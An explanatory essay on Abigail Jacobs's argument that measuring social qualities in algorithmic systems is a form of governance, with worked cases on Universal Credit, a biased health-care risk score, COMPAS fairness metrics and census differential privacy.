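# Abigail Z. Jacobs's "Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI"

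## The essay and the account of measurement behind it

*Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) is a short essay by Abigail Z. Jacobs, who teaches information science and complex systems at the University of Michigan. It is about how people who build computer systems turn social qualities into numbers. A bank's software needs a number for creditworthiness, and a hiring tool needs one for the quality of an employee. Neither quality can be measured directly, so someone has to decide what will stand for it. Companies and researchers call efforts to keep such systems fair and accountable "responsible AI."

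Jacobs wrote the essay for the Workshop on Responsible AI at KDD 2021, a data mining conference, and posted it on the preprint server arXiv on 13 September 2021. The essay is about four pages long, excluding references, and Jacobs's website lists it as a "working draft". It is conceptual and presents no experiment or new data. Jacobs argues that choices about how to measure a social quality are governance decisions about who belongs in which category or which systems count as fair, though the people who make them seldom see them that way. She also argues that the tests social scientists use to judge a measurement can reveal these decisions, whether designers make them inside a system or others make them about it.

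Those tests and most of the essay's vocabulary come from a longer paper, *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021), published in March of the same year. It brought measurement modelling into computer science from political science, psychology and education research. Jacobs and Wallach objected that computer scientists tend to treat a quality and the data standing in for it as the same thing.

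### From a quality to a number

Measurement starts with a construct, an abstract quality that nobody can observe directly, such as employee quality. The designer then picks an operationalization, an observable stand-in for the construct, which in Jacobs's example is past salary. A measurement model states how the observable data relate to the construct, for instance that quality equals a person's average salary over the last three years. Applying the model to payroll records produces a measurement, one number per person. A firm that promoted people by this number would favour those who had already earned more, and so carry existing gender and racial pay gaps into its judgement of who is good at the job.

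Height seems to need none of this, which is why Jacobs and Wallach begin with it. Even here someone has to decide whether hair and shoes count, and whether standing height is the right thing to record for a person who uses a wheelchair. With those points settled, each reading still contains some error:

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

Here h is the person's true height, ĥₙ is the nth reading and εₙ is the error in that reading. If the errors are normally distributed around zero with a small variance, they cancel out over many readings and the average approaches h. This assumption can fail. Jacobs and Wallach cite research finding that both men and women overstate their height on dating websites, but men do it more often and by more. Averaging does not remove a systematic overstatement, and this error also varies with gender.

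Socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others, is harder to measure because there is no true value for an instrument to read. The simplest approach is to use income as a proxy. If s is status, i is income and î is recorded income, this means assuming that status and income are the same quantity (s = i), and usually also that the records contain no mistakes (î = i), so that s = î. Every proxy is therefore a measurement model, even if the person using it doesn't realise they have chosen one, and the assumptions here are strong. Other models link status and income differently. Income might grow with the square of status, or scatter at random around it. The simple model gives an artist with a large fortune and a small income far too low a status. A designer can correct this by including wealth, education and occupation, but that requires new assumptions about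 how they combine.

### Reliability

Social scientists judge a measurement by whether they can repeat it and whether it is right. Construct reliability concerns repeatability, and is the extent to which similar inputs, possibly at different times, give similar measurements. Jacobs and Wallach concentrate on test–retest reliability, which means that repeated measurements agree as long as the construct itself has not changed. In one of their examples, a statistical model that inferred teaching quality from pupils' test scores rated a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching rarely improves that fast, so it is more likely that the model was measuring something else.

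Another example comes from Universal Credit, a monthly UK benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. In 2020 the Department for Work and Pensions cut the payment by 63 pence for each pound a person earned, though parents and some people with health conditions could first earn a "work allowance" without any reduction. The department's software calculated a month's earnings by adding up the wages that arrived within a one-month window, whose start depended on the date of the person's claim. But paydays move when the usual date falls on a weekend or a bank holiday. If an employer pays £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, both payments can land in one window, in which case the software counted £2,000 as the person's monthly wage.

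This happened to a single mother in London whom Human Rights Watch interviewed for *Automated Hardship* (2020) and called Janet. She earned a regular monthly wage, but her first three payments were £388, £2,020 and £1,406. The first was more than £1,000 short of what the family needed for rent and bills. Such swings did not even out over a year, because in a month when the software recorded no wage, the claimant had no earnings to set the work allowance against and lost it. The Court of Appeal, in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), put the lower rate of the allowance at £292, so each such month cost a typical claimant 63% of that, or about £184.

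Jacobs and Wallach argue that a test–retest check might have exposed the fault before anyone lost money. The check would move the start of the window and see whether the same person's income stays the same. Instead it took a court case, in which the judges ruled in June 2020 that the department had acted irrationally in refusing to fix the problem. Osborne explains in *UC and 'double payment' of wages* that rules that took effect on 16 November let officials split a double monthly wage across two assessment periods.

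### Validity

A measurement can be perfectly repeatable and still be wrong, as with a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy. Construct validity is the extent to which measurements mean what people say they mean and serve their purpose. For Jacobs and Wallach it is always a matter of degree, which a designer has to support with evidence and argument. They distinguish seven aspects:

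- Face validity: the measurements look plausible.
- Content validity: the operationalization fully captures the construct, given a stated understanding of it.
- Convergent validity: the measurements agree with other, well-tested measurements of the same construct.
- Discriminant validity: the measurements follow other constructs only as far as those constructs really are related.
- Predictive validity: the measurements help to predict related facts that the model did not use.
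- Hypothesis validity: the measurements support substantive hypotheses about the construct.
- Consequential validity: the effects of using the measurements, on the world and on the construct itself, are acceptable. (Measurement theorists dispute whether this belongs to validity at all.)

Their best-documented case of a validity failure comes from American health care. Many US health systems run programs that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are scarce, so the systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. Outside researchers rarely get data on such software, but Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), obtained one product's inputs and outputs in live use, along with the later health records of the people it scored. The sample included 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at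 one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for the program, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The software predicted costs well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, a small difference. But the program was meant for the sickest patients, and at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. This gap arose because spending depends on getting care as well as needing it. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year, so an accurate forecast of cost would understate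 how ill they were.

Of the seven aspects, Jacobs and Wallach find that content validity fails, because cost reflects access to care as well as health. They also see threats to discriminant and predictive validity, since scores varied with race in a way that need would not explain, and patients with equal predicted costs did not have equal health. They note that only 18% of the patients the software selected were Black. That figure proves little by itself, because Black patients made up only 11.9% of the sample and so were selected at a disproportionately high rate. The evidence of bias comes from comparing patients' health at equal scores.

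Obermeyer and colleagues estimated in two ways how large the Black share would have been if need had been measured by health. They first ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the outcome to predict. A model that predicted costs gave a top group that was 14.1% Black, while one that predicted active chronic conditions gave 26.7%. The 26.7% is the better guide to what a developer could expect from changing the outcome alone, because it comes from an actual model, whereas the 46.5% describes an ideal ranking with no racial gap in health at the cut-off.

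### How many harms are mismatches?

Jacobs and Wallach claim that many of the harms discussed in the fairness literature result directly from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalization. In the later essay, Jacobs drops the "many" and writes that fairness-related harms emerge when there is such a mismatch. The term covers more than discrimination, since Jacobs notes in slides for *Measurement as governance*, an April 2021 talk, that these harms are not necessarily biases and not necessarily unequal. They can therefore include the harm from Universal Credit, where the loss depended on how a payday happened to fall relative to the date of a claim.

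The claim is very well supported for the health-care software. After the study, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the company on a version that kept the same data and training process but predicted a blend of health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a drop of 84%. Because only the operationalization changed, this is strong evidence that it was the main cause of the disparity.

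Universal Credit is not a clear-cut case of mismatch. The regulation required officials to base earned income on "the actual amounts received in that period", and the claimant in the example did receive £2,000. The government argued before the Court of Appeal that the software was doing what the regulation required. On that reading, the measurement was accurate but the rule was bad. The case is still a mismatch if the system was supposed to measure a person's monthly wage, since the rule was a poor stand-in for that. But the two sides disagreed partly about what the system was supposed to measure. The lower court had read the same regulation as requiring an adjustment when wages belonged to a different month.

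Another difficulty is that mismatches are very common. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) consider label bias, a systematic error in the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, to be present in virtually all real-world uses of algorithms. In their main example, arrest records, adding a person's neighbourhood to a model can improve its predictions of arrest but worsen its predictions of crime, because police make more arrests where there are more police. Extra information generally helps if the recorded outcome differs from the true one only by independent random noise.

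This supports Jacobs and Wallach's important point that good predictions of the stand-in, the usual test in computer science, can hide a serious mismatch. But if almost every system has a mismatch, finding one cannot explain why some systems do damage and others do not. That depends on whether the error is systematic, whom it affects and what decision follows from the score. Mismatches are also difficult to check for, because researchers rarely have data on the true outcome. The hospital records were unusual in containing data on both cost and health.

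Some harms seem to involve no mismeasurement. Human Rights Watch documented several in Universal Credit. New claimants waited about five weeks for a first payment, and some fell into debt; a better record of their income would not have shortened the wait. Workers at the bakery chain Greggs who received the benefit kept only £75 of a £300 holiday bonus, because the means test offset the rest. Recording the bonus more accurately would not have changed that result, so an objection to it is an objection to the rate at which the benefit shrinks. Other cases do fit the theory. In one, the department treated online evidence as a measure of effort and cut a father's payments because he had not submitted any. He could not read or write, and had looked for work by going round shops in person.

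Jacobs and Wallach themselves mention other causes identified in the literature, including too little data about some groups and social biases in training data. They could also reply to the Greggs case that consequential validity covers the effects of using a measurement, so an accurate figure put to an unjust use could still count as a failure of validity. That reply would extend the framework to more harms, but it would weaken the original claim, because the failure would no longer be one of measuring the wrong thing.

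## How a measurement choice becomes a governance decision

Jacobs's claim about governance can survive these doubts, because it concerns the choices behind a measurement, whether or not the measurement goes wrong. The argument in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* runs in four steps:

1. Measuring a social quality requires assumptions about what the quality is and which data reflect it.
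2. Each assumption is a decision, since someone could have assumed something else.
3. These decisions reflect values, and they shape what a system can do and to whom.
4. The people who make them are therefore governing, usually without anyone noticing.

The earlier discussion of proxies supports the first step, since even a bare income figure is a model of a person's status. The second step holds only if "decision" includes choices made without weighing the alternatives. Jacobs accepts that designers may never have thought about the consequences of their assumptions. A programmer who copies a two-option gender field from an old form has made a decision in this sense, because a different field was possible, even if the programmer never considered one. This step therefore can't settle who is to blame.

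The values behind a choice can also be hard to see. Jacobs notes that existing practices and available data constrain what designers measure, and a team may use salaries because payroll is the only database it can get. Even so, the team has judged salary to be good enough, and that judgement disadvantages underpaid staff. Whether such a choice is a governance decision depends on what counts as governance. Jacobs doesn't define the term in the essay but uses it broadly, for decisions that shape what a system can and cannot do. Jacobs was still describing measurement as "a technology of governance" two years later, in the seminar abstract *The Hidden Governance of AI* (2023).

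### Decisions inside a system and decisions about it

Jacobs finds such decisions in two places. The first is governance in AI, which covers what happens inside a system: which data it uses, what it predicts, what its variables are called and who can see them. In one of her examples, a designer makes gender a field with two options and requires users to pick one to open an account. What may have looked like a detail of database design now limits who can use the service, because a nonbinary person has to misreport their gender or go without. In less stark examples, a company may show certain advertisements only to people whose income its software has guessed, or call one button "Friend" and another "Like", which affects what users think they are doing when they press it.

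AI governance includes deciding whether a system works as expected, whether it is ready to use and in which settings, and whether it is fair, robust or responsible. Calling a system "fair" or "ready" depends on what the word means, which someone has to decide before anyone can test for it. A team might declare a hiring tool ready because it predicts well on data from the company that built it, while a buyer in another country would want to know how it handles applicants there. Jacobs treats choosing the test as part of measurement, and therefore as governance.

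Decisions inside a system can limit what people can find out about it. Suppose auditors later check whether the service that uses the two-option gender field is fair across genders. They can compare men with women, but the people who could not open an account left no records, so the service could pass.

### A promotion, step by step

Jacobs's hiring example, in which past salary stands in for employee quality, shows how several small choices add up to a policy. Take two invented employees, Carl and Dana, who do equally good work. Carl has earned 72,000 in each of the last three years. Dana earned 57,000 in the first two, until the firm noticed that it was underpaying her and raised her salary to 72,000. The firm's software scores quality as average salary over three years:

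Carl: (72,000 + 72,000 + 72,000) / 3 = 72,000

Dana: (57,000 + 57,000 + 72,000) / 3 = 62,000

The firm promotes anyone who scores at least 65,000, so it promotes Carl and not Dana.

| Choice | Policy it sets | Who could have contested it |
|---|---|---|
| Promote people for "employee quality" | Merit counts, and seniority does not | Staff and managers who would weigh other things |
| Use past salary as the stand-in | The firm's earlier pay decisions become evidence of merit | Payroll staff or a union, who might know about pay gaps |
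| Average over three years | Underpayment still counts after the firm has corrected it | Dana, whose current salary equals Carl's |
| Set the cut-off at 65,000 | Who advances, and how many | Managers who know whether a score of 62,000 means worse work |

Changing any one of the last three choices could change the result. If the model used current salary, both would score 72,000 and the firm would promote both. With a cut-off of 60,000 it would also promote both, and with a cut-off of 75,000 it would promote neither. If Dana's pay stays the same, her average next year will be 67,000 and she will pass without getting any better at her job.

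Dana has the most reason to object, but it would be hard for her to do so. She would see a low score for "quality" and could not say what was wrong with it until she learned that it is an average of her pay. She faces both hidden assumptions and obscured power, which Jacobs listed in her April 2021 talk among the obstacles to assessing such systems.

The example also shows that "measurement is governance" is a little too simple, because a measurement sets policy only when someone attaches consequences to it. Salary and the three-year average are measurement choices, but the cut-off and the restriction on who may open an account are rules about what to do with the result. The firm could use the same salary figures to look for pay gaps, which might help Dana.

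### Racial categories in fairness research

Researchers can at least partly check the claim that these choices usually go unseen. Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023) did so for race in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*. Researchers who test software for racial bias must first sort people into groups, and their results depend on how they do it. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) had already complained in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* that the field treated race as a fixed attribute of a person, when it is a product of institutions and social relations.

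Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs started with every paper from the first three years (2018 to 2020) of FAccT, a leading conference on the fairness of computer systems. They kept those with a word such as "fair", "bias" or "disparate" in the abstract and a mention of race or racism in the text. After they removed false matches and five extended abstracts, 60 papers remained. Abdu read these line by line and labelled how each described race and which values it expressed. Abdu also recorded the racial categories, the treatment of multiracial people and any reason the researchers gave for their choices.

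Of the 60 papers, 24 mentioned race without turning it into categories, and another 12 left the categories abstract, for users of the method to fill in. The remaining 24 used 14 different sets of categories. The most common set, used in 11 papers, was Black and white. None used the exact categories of the US census. One paper reported results for three sets and did not make clear whether the people first counted as Asian or Hispanic were later moved into "Other" or dropped from the analysis.

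Only 13 of the 60 papers gave any reason for their choice of racial categories, but many of the 60 had no specific categories to justify. Of the 24 that did, 9 gave a reason. Some of the reasons were practical. One team's algorithms could handle only two groups, and another kept the categories that the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office had used in its records. A third team had no data on race and used the first two-valued variable in its dataset as a substitute.

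Only 3 of the 24 papers stated how they handled multiracial people: one put them in a "mixed" group, one counted them as "other" and one left them out. A researcher comparing Black and white people could also count a person with one Black and one white parent in both groups. These options can produce different disparities from the same data, and Abdu and colleagues warn that someone could pick categories that hide discrimination.

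The study is good evidence that such choices often go unstated. It is weaker evidence that nobody thought about them, since researchers may have had reasons they left out for lack of space, and Abdu and colleagues did not interview them. One person did all the coding, and Abdu and colleagues do not claim that the results hold beyond their sample. The sample is also early, although Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, still found little attention to justifying racial categories. But people who write for a fairness conference have more reason than most to explain how they define race, so practice elsewhere in computer science may well be worse.

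The findings also modestly support the premise that these decisions reflect values. Papers that stressed justice more often described race as a matter of social status than of legal protection. Those that stressed accuracy or efficiency often called it a "sensitive attribute", a term from privacy research that does not specify what makes race different from other variables. This is a correlation in a small sample, but we would expect it if researchers' aims shaped their categories.

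### Public agencies and bought software

A private firm can promote whomever it likes within the law and owes Dana no public explanation of its cut-off, but government agencies usually owe the public more. *The Hidden Governance in AI* (Jacobs and Mulligan, 2022), an essay for The Regulatory Review, applies the argument to these agencies. Deirdre Mulligan is a professor of information at Berkeley who also works on administrative law, the law that controls how agencies make decisions.

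Jacobs and Mulligan's most useful example is software that sorts public comments. Before a US federal agency adopts a binding rule, it normally has to publish a proposal, invite written comments and explain its final decision, a procedure known as notice and comment. Some proposals attract thousands of comments, and a tool can surface the relevant ones, pick out new information and suppress duplicates. The tool needs a definition of relevance. Staff members might have disagreed about which comments mattered, but the software applies a single definition, which may come from a vendor and may never be shown to staff. Jacobs and Mulligan conclude that defining relevance is governance, because it directs officials' attention.

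If ten thousand people send an agency the same comment, a tool that suppresses duplicates gives them the weight of one. That makes sense if comments exist to bring the agency new facts, but much less sense if they also show how strongly people feel. A programmer who sets the threshold for a "duplicate" therefore takes a side on what comments are for, in a procedure that lets the public object to government decisions.

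Agencies often buy such systems, and Mulligan and Bamberger's *Procurement as Policy* (2019) explains why this hides the choices built into them. Purchasing rules focus on things like price and fair competition between bidders, and generally only a losing bidder can challenge a contract. The law largely exempts contracts from the procedures for making policy, so an agency can adopt a policy by buying software, without deliberating about it or consulting anyone.

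Wisconsin seems to have done this with COMPAS, commercial software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. When Eric Loomis challenged its use in sentencing, no court, including the state's supreme court, could establish how the software used gender. The US Solicitor General conceded that the use of gender raised "a serious constitutional question", but advised the US Supreme Court not to take the case, partly because it was unclear how COMPAS accounted for gender. Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that the state had ever deliberated about this, and conclude that the state left the decision to the vendor.

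They also cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent open-records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail about how it was developed. Most jurisdictions had no record of what problem the software was supposed to solve. This study is closer to Jacobs's claim than the study of racial categories, because these agencies were using the systems on real people. Local governments may have even less control when AI proposals bypass the usual bidding process, a problem that Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* raises.

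Jacobs and Mulligan recommend that agencies write down what concept a system is supposed to measure and how it measures it, so that their own experts can question the assumptions before the software is in use. Some choices, including how to define a concept like fairness and how to put it into numbers, should then go to the public through notice and comment or other means, such as consultations and joint design exercises. Jacobs and Mulligan regard two kinds of decision as "clear candidates" for public input: turning a vague standard such as "appropriate" into a fixed number, and preferring one type of error to another, such as wrongly refusing a benefit over wrongly paying it.

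### Which choices count as policy

This list also helps to answer the objection that "governance" is being used too broadly. If the term covers both the name of a button and the length of a prison sentence, it no longer distinguishes anything. An agency could not hold a public consultation on every line of code, and calling all of it governance doesn't help the agency decide where to start.

Mulligan and Bamberger reply that administrative law already makes such distinctions. They propose two tests. One is whether a choice limits what officials can later decide in matters that affect people's rights. The other is whether it is a value judgement about how to carry out a law, one that neither the law nor technical knowledge dictates. Systems that only support internal management, such as computer security monitoring, would mostly fall outside these tests.

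The cited cases involve choices much like those in software. In *Pickus v. United States Board of Parole* (1974), a federal appeals court reviewed a table that set how many months a prisoner would serve, based on six classes of offence and four classes of a numerical score. The board called the table a mere statement of policy, but the judges held that the public should have had a chance to take part in making it, because working out the score was mechanical and left officials little discretion. In a 1990 case about carbon monoxide monitors in mines, judges sent a decision back to the agency because it had considered the danger of missed alarms but ignored the danger of false ones.

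The best-known case on numerical rules is *Hoctor v. United States Department of Agriculture*, decided by the Seventh Circuit in 1996. A regulation required animal housing to be strong enough to contain the animals. Patrick Hoctor, who kept lions, tigers and other big cats in Indiana, had built a six-foot fence around his compound at the suggestion of a government vet. A year later, the department told its inspectors in an internal memo that the outer fence had to be at least eight feet high. Judge Richard Posner held that this rule was invalid without notice and comment. The eight-foot minimum could not be derived from the regulation, any more than seven and a half or ten feet could, so dealers who would have to rebuild their fences were entitled to argue about the department's choice first.

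Under these tests, an agency that used the salary score would have to justify the 65,000 cut-off, because that figure can't be derived from the idea of good work. It would probably not have to justify calling a button "Like". The reply therefore works only within limits. The Seventh Circuit also said that some numerical rules are ordinary interpretation. Officials diagnosing black-lung disease, for example, could take their numbers from established medical criteria, and even the eight-foot rule would have been easier to defend if dealers could have rebutted it by showing that a lower fence was safe. So a number is only a sign of policymaking. Lawyers also find the boundary unclear, and *Legislative Rules, Nonlegislative Rules, and the Perils of the Short Cut* records that people have called it "tenuous" and "baffling".

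More importantly, the cases concern rules that officials wrote down, and Mulligan and Bamberger argue that courts should treat software design the same way. Their tests are also about public power, so they do not cover the firm that refused Dana or the website with two gender options. The argument therefore supports a narrower claim than Jacobs's original one. Some measurement choices are policy, and for public agencies there is a workable but imprecise way to tell which.

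### Public comment on the 2020 census

Disclosing a choice may still give the public no power over it. The US Census Bureau is a hard test of this claim because it disclosed a great deal. In *Algorithmic Transparency and Participation through the Handoff Lens*, Abdu, Chambers, Mulligan and Jacobs (2024) used public documents to study how the Bureau changed its privacy protections for the 2020 census.

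A law known as Title 13 requires the Census Bureau to keep people's answers confidential. For earlier censuses, its statisticians swapped some records between places and suppressed some tables. They kept the details secret because anyone who knew them might undo the protection. *Transparent Privacy is Principled Privacy* (2020) recounts that when the Bureau attacked its own 2010 tables, it faithfully reconstructed the records of as much as 17% of the US population. The Bureau switched to differential privacy, which adds random noise to the published figures in an amount controlled by a parameter called ε (epsilon). In the standard definition, changing one person's record can alter the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. That factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, so the results reveal very little about any individual. Raising ε to 3 increases the factor to about 20,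 which allows more accurate statistics but weakens privacy.

This protection doesn't depend on secrecy, so the Bureau could show people how it worked. It published the source code and, between 2018 and 2021, six sets of demonstration data showing how the new method would have changed the 2010 census results. It also invited comments, held workshops, consulted tribal leaders and made videos for the general public.

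Some of this changed the result. People who worked with the demonstration data found serious distortions caused by a later step that removed negative and fractional counts, and the Bureau revised its system. It also chose a much higher ε than it had first proposed, and said it did so in response to users. These changes suggest that publishing a choice can give outsiders influence over it.

But outsiders had influence mainly over ε. They had no say in whether differential privacy was the right way to understand confidentiality or in which counts the Bureau would publish without noise. In 2010 the Bureau had published the exact number of people in each census block, its smallest unit of area, but in 2020 it added noise to the population of every area smaller than a state. The National Congress of American Indians asked for exact state-level figures for tribal areas, and the Bureau refused.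 The organization also complained that the language used in the consultations was too technical for the people attending. In 2021, more than 50 researchers, technologists and city officials asked for the noisy data from before the later corrections because they needed it to evaluate the system. The Bureau did not release such a file, for the 2010 demonstration data, until April 2023.

According to boyd and Sarathy in *Differential Perspectives*, the change also exposed limitations that census data had always had, and weakened people's trust in both the data and the Bureau. Many users had trusted the older figures without realising that the Bureau altered those too, so the loss of trust isn't clearly a failure of openness. But it does mean that an agency can't expect to be rewarded for being open.

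This is one case, and a study of public documents can't show what officials would have done under more pressure. Still, the case exposes a problem with the advice to agencies. Jacobs and Mulligan call numbers like epsilon clear candidates for public comment, but Abdu and colleagues argue that the focus on epsilon narrowed the debate to a trade-off between privacy and accuracy. Jacobs and Mulligan's advice also covers how a concept is defined, so an agency that followed all of it would have asked the public what confidentiality should mean before asking about epsilon. The Bureau didn't ask the public that question and relied on its own reading of Title 13.

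## Testing measurements of fairness, robustness and responsibility

In *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, Jacobs recommends assessing content validity and consequential validity, the two aspects of validity Jacobs considers best suited to governance. Assessing content validity means stating what a construct is taken to be. Assessing consequential validity means tracking what happens once people act on a measurement, including any change in how they understand the construct. These tests would expose a choice like the one the Census Bureau made when it decided for itself what confidentiality meant and then asked the public about a number. Jacobs expects data scientists to already know several other aspects of validity under different names.

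Jacobs mentions reliability only briefly, as something engineers check when they test a model on new data. Such testing shows whether a model works for people who were not in its training data, so it only loosely matches a test–retest check, which measures the same person twice. Testing the Universal Credit software on new claimants might well have missed its fault, which appeared when the same person's month started on a different day.

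### Content validity and contested constructs

Jacobs asks whether people agree on how to understand a construct before asking whether an operationalization matches a given understanding of it. People do not agree on how to understand fairness, which Jacobs calls "essentially contested".

The phrase "essentially contested" comes from the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who applied it to ideas such as art and democracy in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1955). He argued that people who disagree about what is truly democratic need not be confused, because each side can have good reasons, and that argument may never end the dispute. Jacobs and Wallach use the term a little more loosely, for any construct with several understandings that depend on context and sometimes conflict. They also apply it to race, gender and the similarity of two people.

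Some measurement traditions hold that content validity requires a single agreed understanding of what is being measured. Jacobs and Wallach think this is impractical, and ask only that designers state which understanding they are using. Jacobs adds that a system built without agreement still uses some definition. Suppose a bank never discusses fairness but checks that it approves the same share of men and women for loans. It has adopted equal approval rates as its definition of fairness, whether or not anyone meant to.

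If designers only have to match the understanding they state, they can state a convenient one, and the bank would pass easily. Jacobs and Wallach partly answer this problem by arguing that statistical comparisons between groups leave out much of what people mean by fairness. They cite the philosopher Richard Arneson, who describes four conceptions of equal opportunity, and they think such comparisons could capture at most one or two. A content validity check can therefore reveal what the bank's definition omits, but it doesn't require the bank to change the definition.

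### Two definitions of fairness for COMPAS

The best-known dispute over a definition of fairness is about COMPAS, the reoffending score in the Loomis case. Officials in Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In May 2016, ProPublica's investigation *Machine Bias* reported that COMPAS wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate for white defendants.

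ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained scores from 2013 and 2014, matched them to criminal records, and generally counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated anything above 4 as "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
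| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share scored higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Share scored low risk, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Share who reoffended, among those scored higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica called COMPAS biased because it lacked error-rate balance, which means equal rates of each kind of error across races. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that people it scored as higher risk reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race, so the score meant much the same for everyone. This property is called predictive parity.

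Both sides had done their sums correctly. As Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed, an imperfect score cannot have both properties when groups reoffend at different rates. The proof rests on one equation:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people scored higher risk who reoffend.
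- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the software scores as low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the software scores as higher risk.

To see where the equation comes from, suppose the software scores 1,000 people with a base rate of 0.5, and has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3. Of the 500 who reoffend, it flags 70%, or 350. Those 350 make up 60% of everyone it flags, so it flags about 583 people, 233 of them wrongly. Since 500 people do not reoffend, the false positive rate is 233/500, or about 0.47.

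In another group of 1,000 people, with a base rate of 0.3 and the same PPV and FNR, the software catches 210 of 300 reoffenders and flags 350 people in all, 140 of them wrongly. Since 700 people did not reoffend, the false positive rate is only 0.20. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, yet people who do not reoffend are over twice as likely to be flagged in the group with more reoffenders.

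A designer could lower the higher false positive rate to 0.20 and keep the PPV at 0.6. By the equation, the false negative rate in that group would then have to rise from 30% to 70%, so the software would miss 70% of that group's reoffenders. Moving the cut-off doesn't remove the problem either. Chouldechova also found a large imbalance at a cut-off of 7, which some critics thought ProPublica should have used.

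### A dispute about values

Jacobs and Wallach argue that the two sides were disagreeing about values. A judge has reason to want predictive parity, so that a given score means the same thing for every defendant. A defendant who would not reoffend has reason to want error-rate balance, so that their chance of being wrongly flagged doesn't depend on their race. Jacobs and Wallach object that arguing in mathematical terms hides this choice from the people it affects most.

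Calling it a dispute about values explains why a better statistical analysis could not have shown that one side was right, but it slightly understates the role of the mathematics. Without Chouldechova's result, an official could have promised both kinds of fairness. The result shows that officials have to choose between them or accept some of each kind of unfairness.

The label doesn't determine which to choose, or whether a legislature, a court or the county should decide. The choice may depend on what officials do with the score. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives a heavier penalty to everyone above the cut-off. If the rule added ten months in jail, the Broward error rates imply that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants would serve an extra 4.5 months on average and white defendants an extra 2.3. If a high score led to drug treatment instead, a false positive might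 do little damage, but a false negative could deny help to someone who needed it.

The dispute is also partly factual. The base rates of 51% and 39% count arrests, and Jacobs and Wallach point out that these include false arrests and miss crimes that lead to no arrest. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, part of the gap in base rates comes from policing, and both sides calculated their statistics from a biased outcome. More accurate predictions would also make the conflict between values matter far less, though they would not remove it. If the PPV in the worked example were 0.9 instead of 0.6, the two false positive rates would be about 0.08 and 0.03, and the gap between them would shrink from 27 percentage points to 4.

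### How scores change what they measure

Jacobs argues that consequential validity matters because how people define a measure changes how they use it, and so changes the world the measure was created for. She takes the idea from Samuel Messick, a researcher at the Educational Testing Service. In education, a test's influence on teaching is called washback, and teaching to the test is a familiar example. Jacobs links this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

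A teacher-scoring system called EVAAS, made by the software company SAS and widely used in the United States, shows how this can happen. It estimates how effective teachers are from changes in their pupils' test scores. Its main model assumes that each teacher is average until the evidence suggests otherwise, and treats a pupil's score roughly as follows:

pupil's score = state or district average + sum of (share of teaching time × teacher's effect) + error

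The sum covers the pupil's current and previous teachers. The model has no separate term for poverty or illness, so anything that holds back a whole class may look like bad teaching. Jacobs and Wallach cite research by Audrey Amrein-Beardsley and Tray Geiger, who found that EVAAS consistently gave lower scores to teachers in schools with more poor pupils, non-white pupils or pupils learning English. Jacobs and Wallach think social inequalities are a far more likely explanation than better teachers avoiding those schools. Welner's *Consequential Validity and the Transformation of Tests* cites research in which differences between teachers explained less than 20% of the variance in pupils' scores.

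A New York teacher's score jumped from 6 to 96. Jacobs and Wallach attribute his scores only to "a value-added model", the general name for systems like EVAAS, so his case is often a useful warning but isn't evidence about EVAAS itself. They do report, however, that critics have found EVAAS unreliable in the same way.

School districts used value-added scores to distribute resources and decide which teachers to keep, often without letting teachers appeal. Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, lost her job after a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. The number of states that made pupils' achievement an important part of teacher evaluation rose from 4 in 2009 to 20 in 2012, according to a count Welner cites from the National Council on Teacher Quality, an advocacy group that favours such policies.

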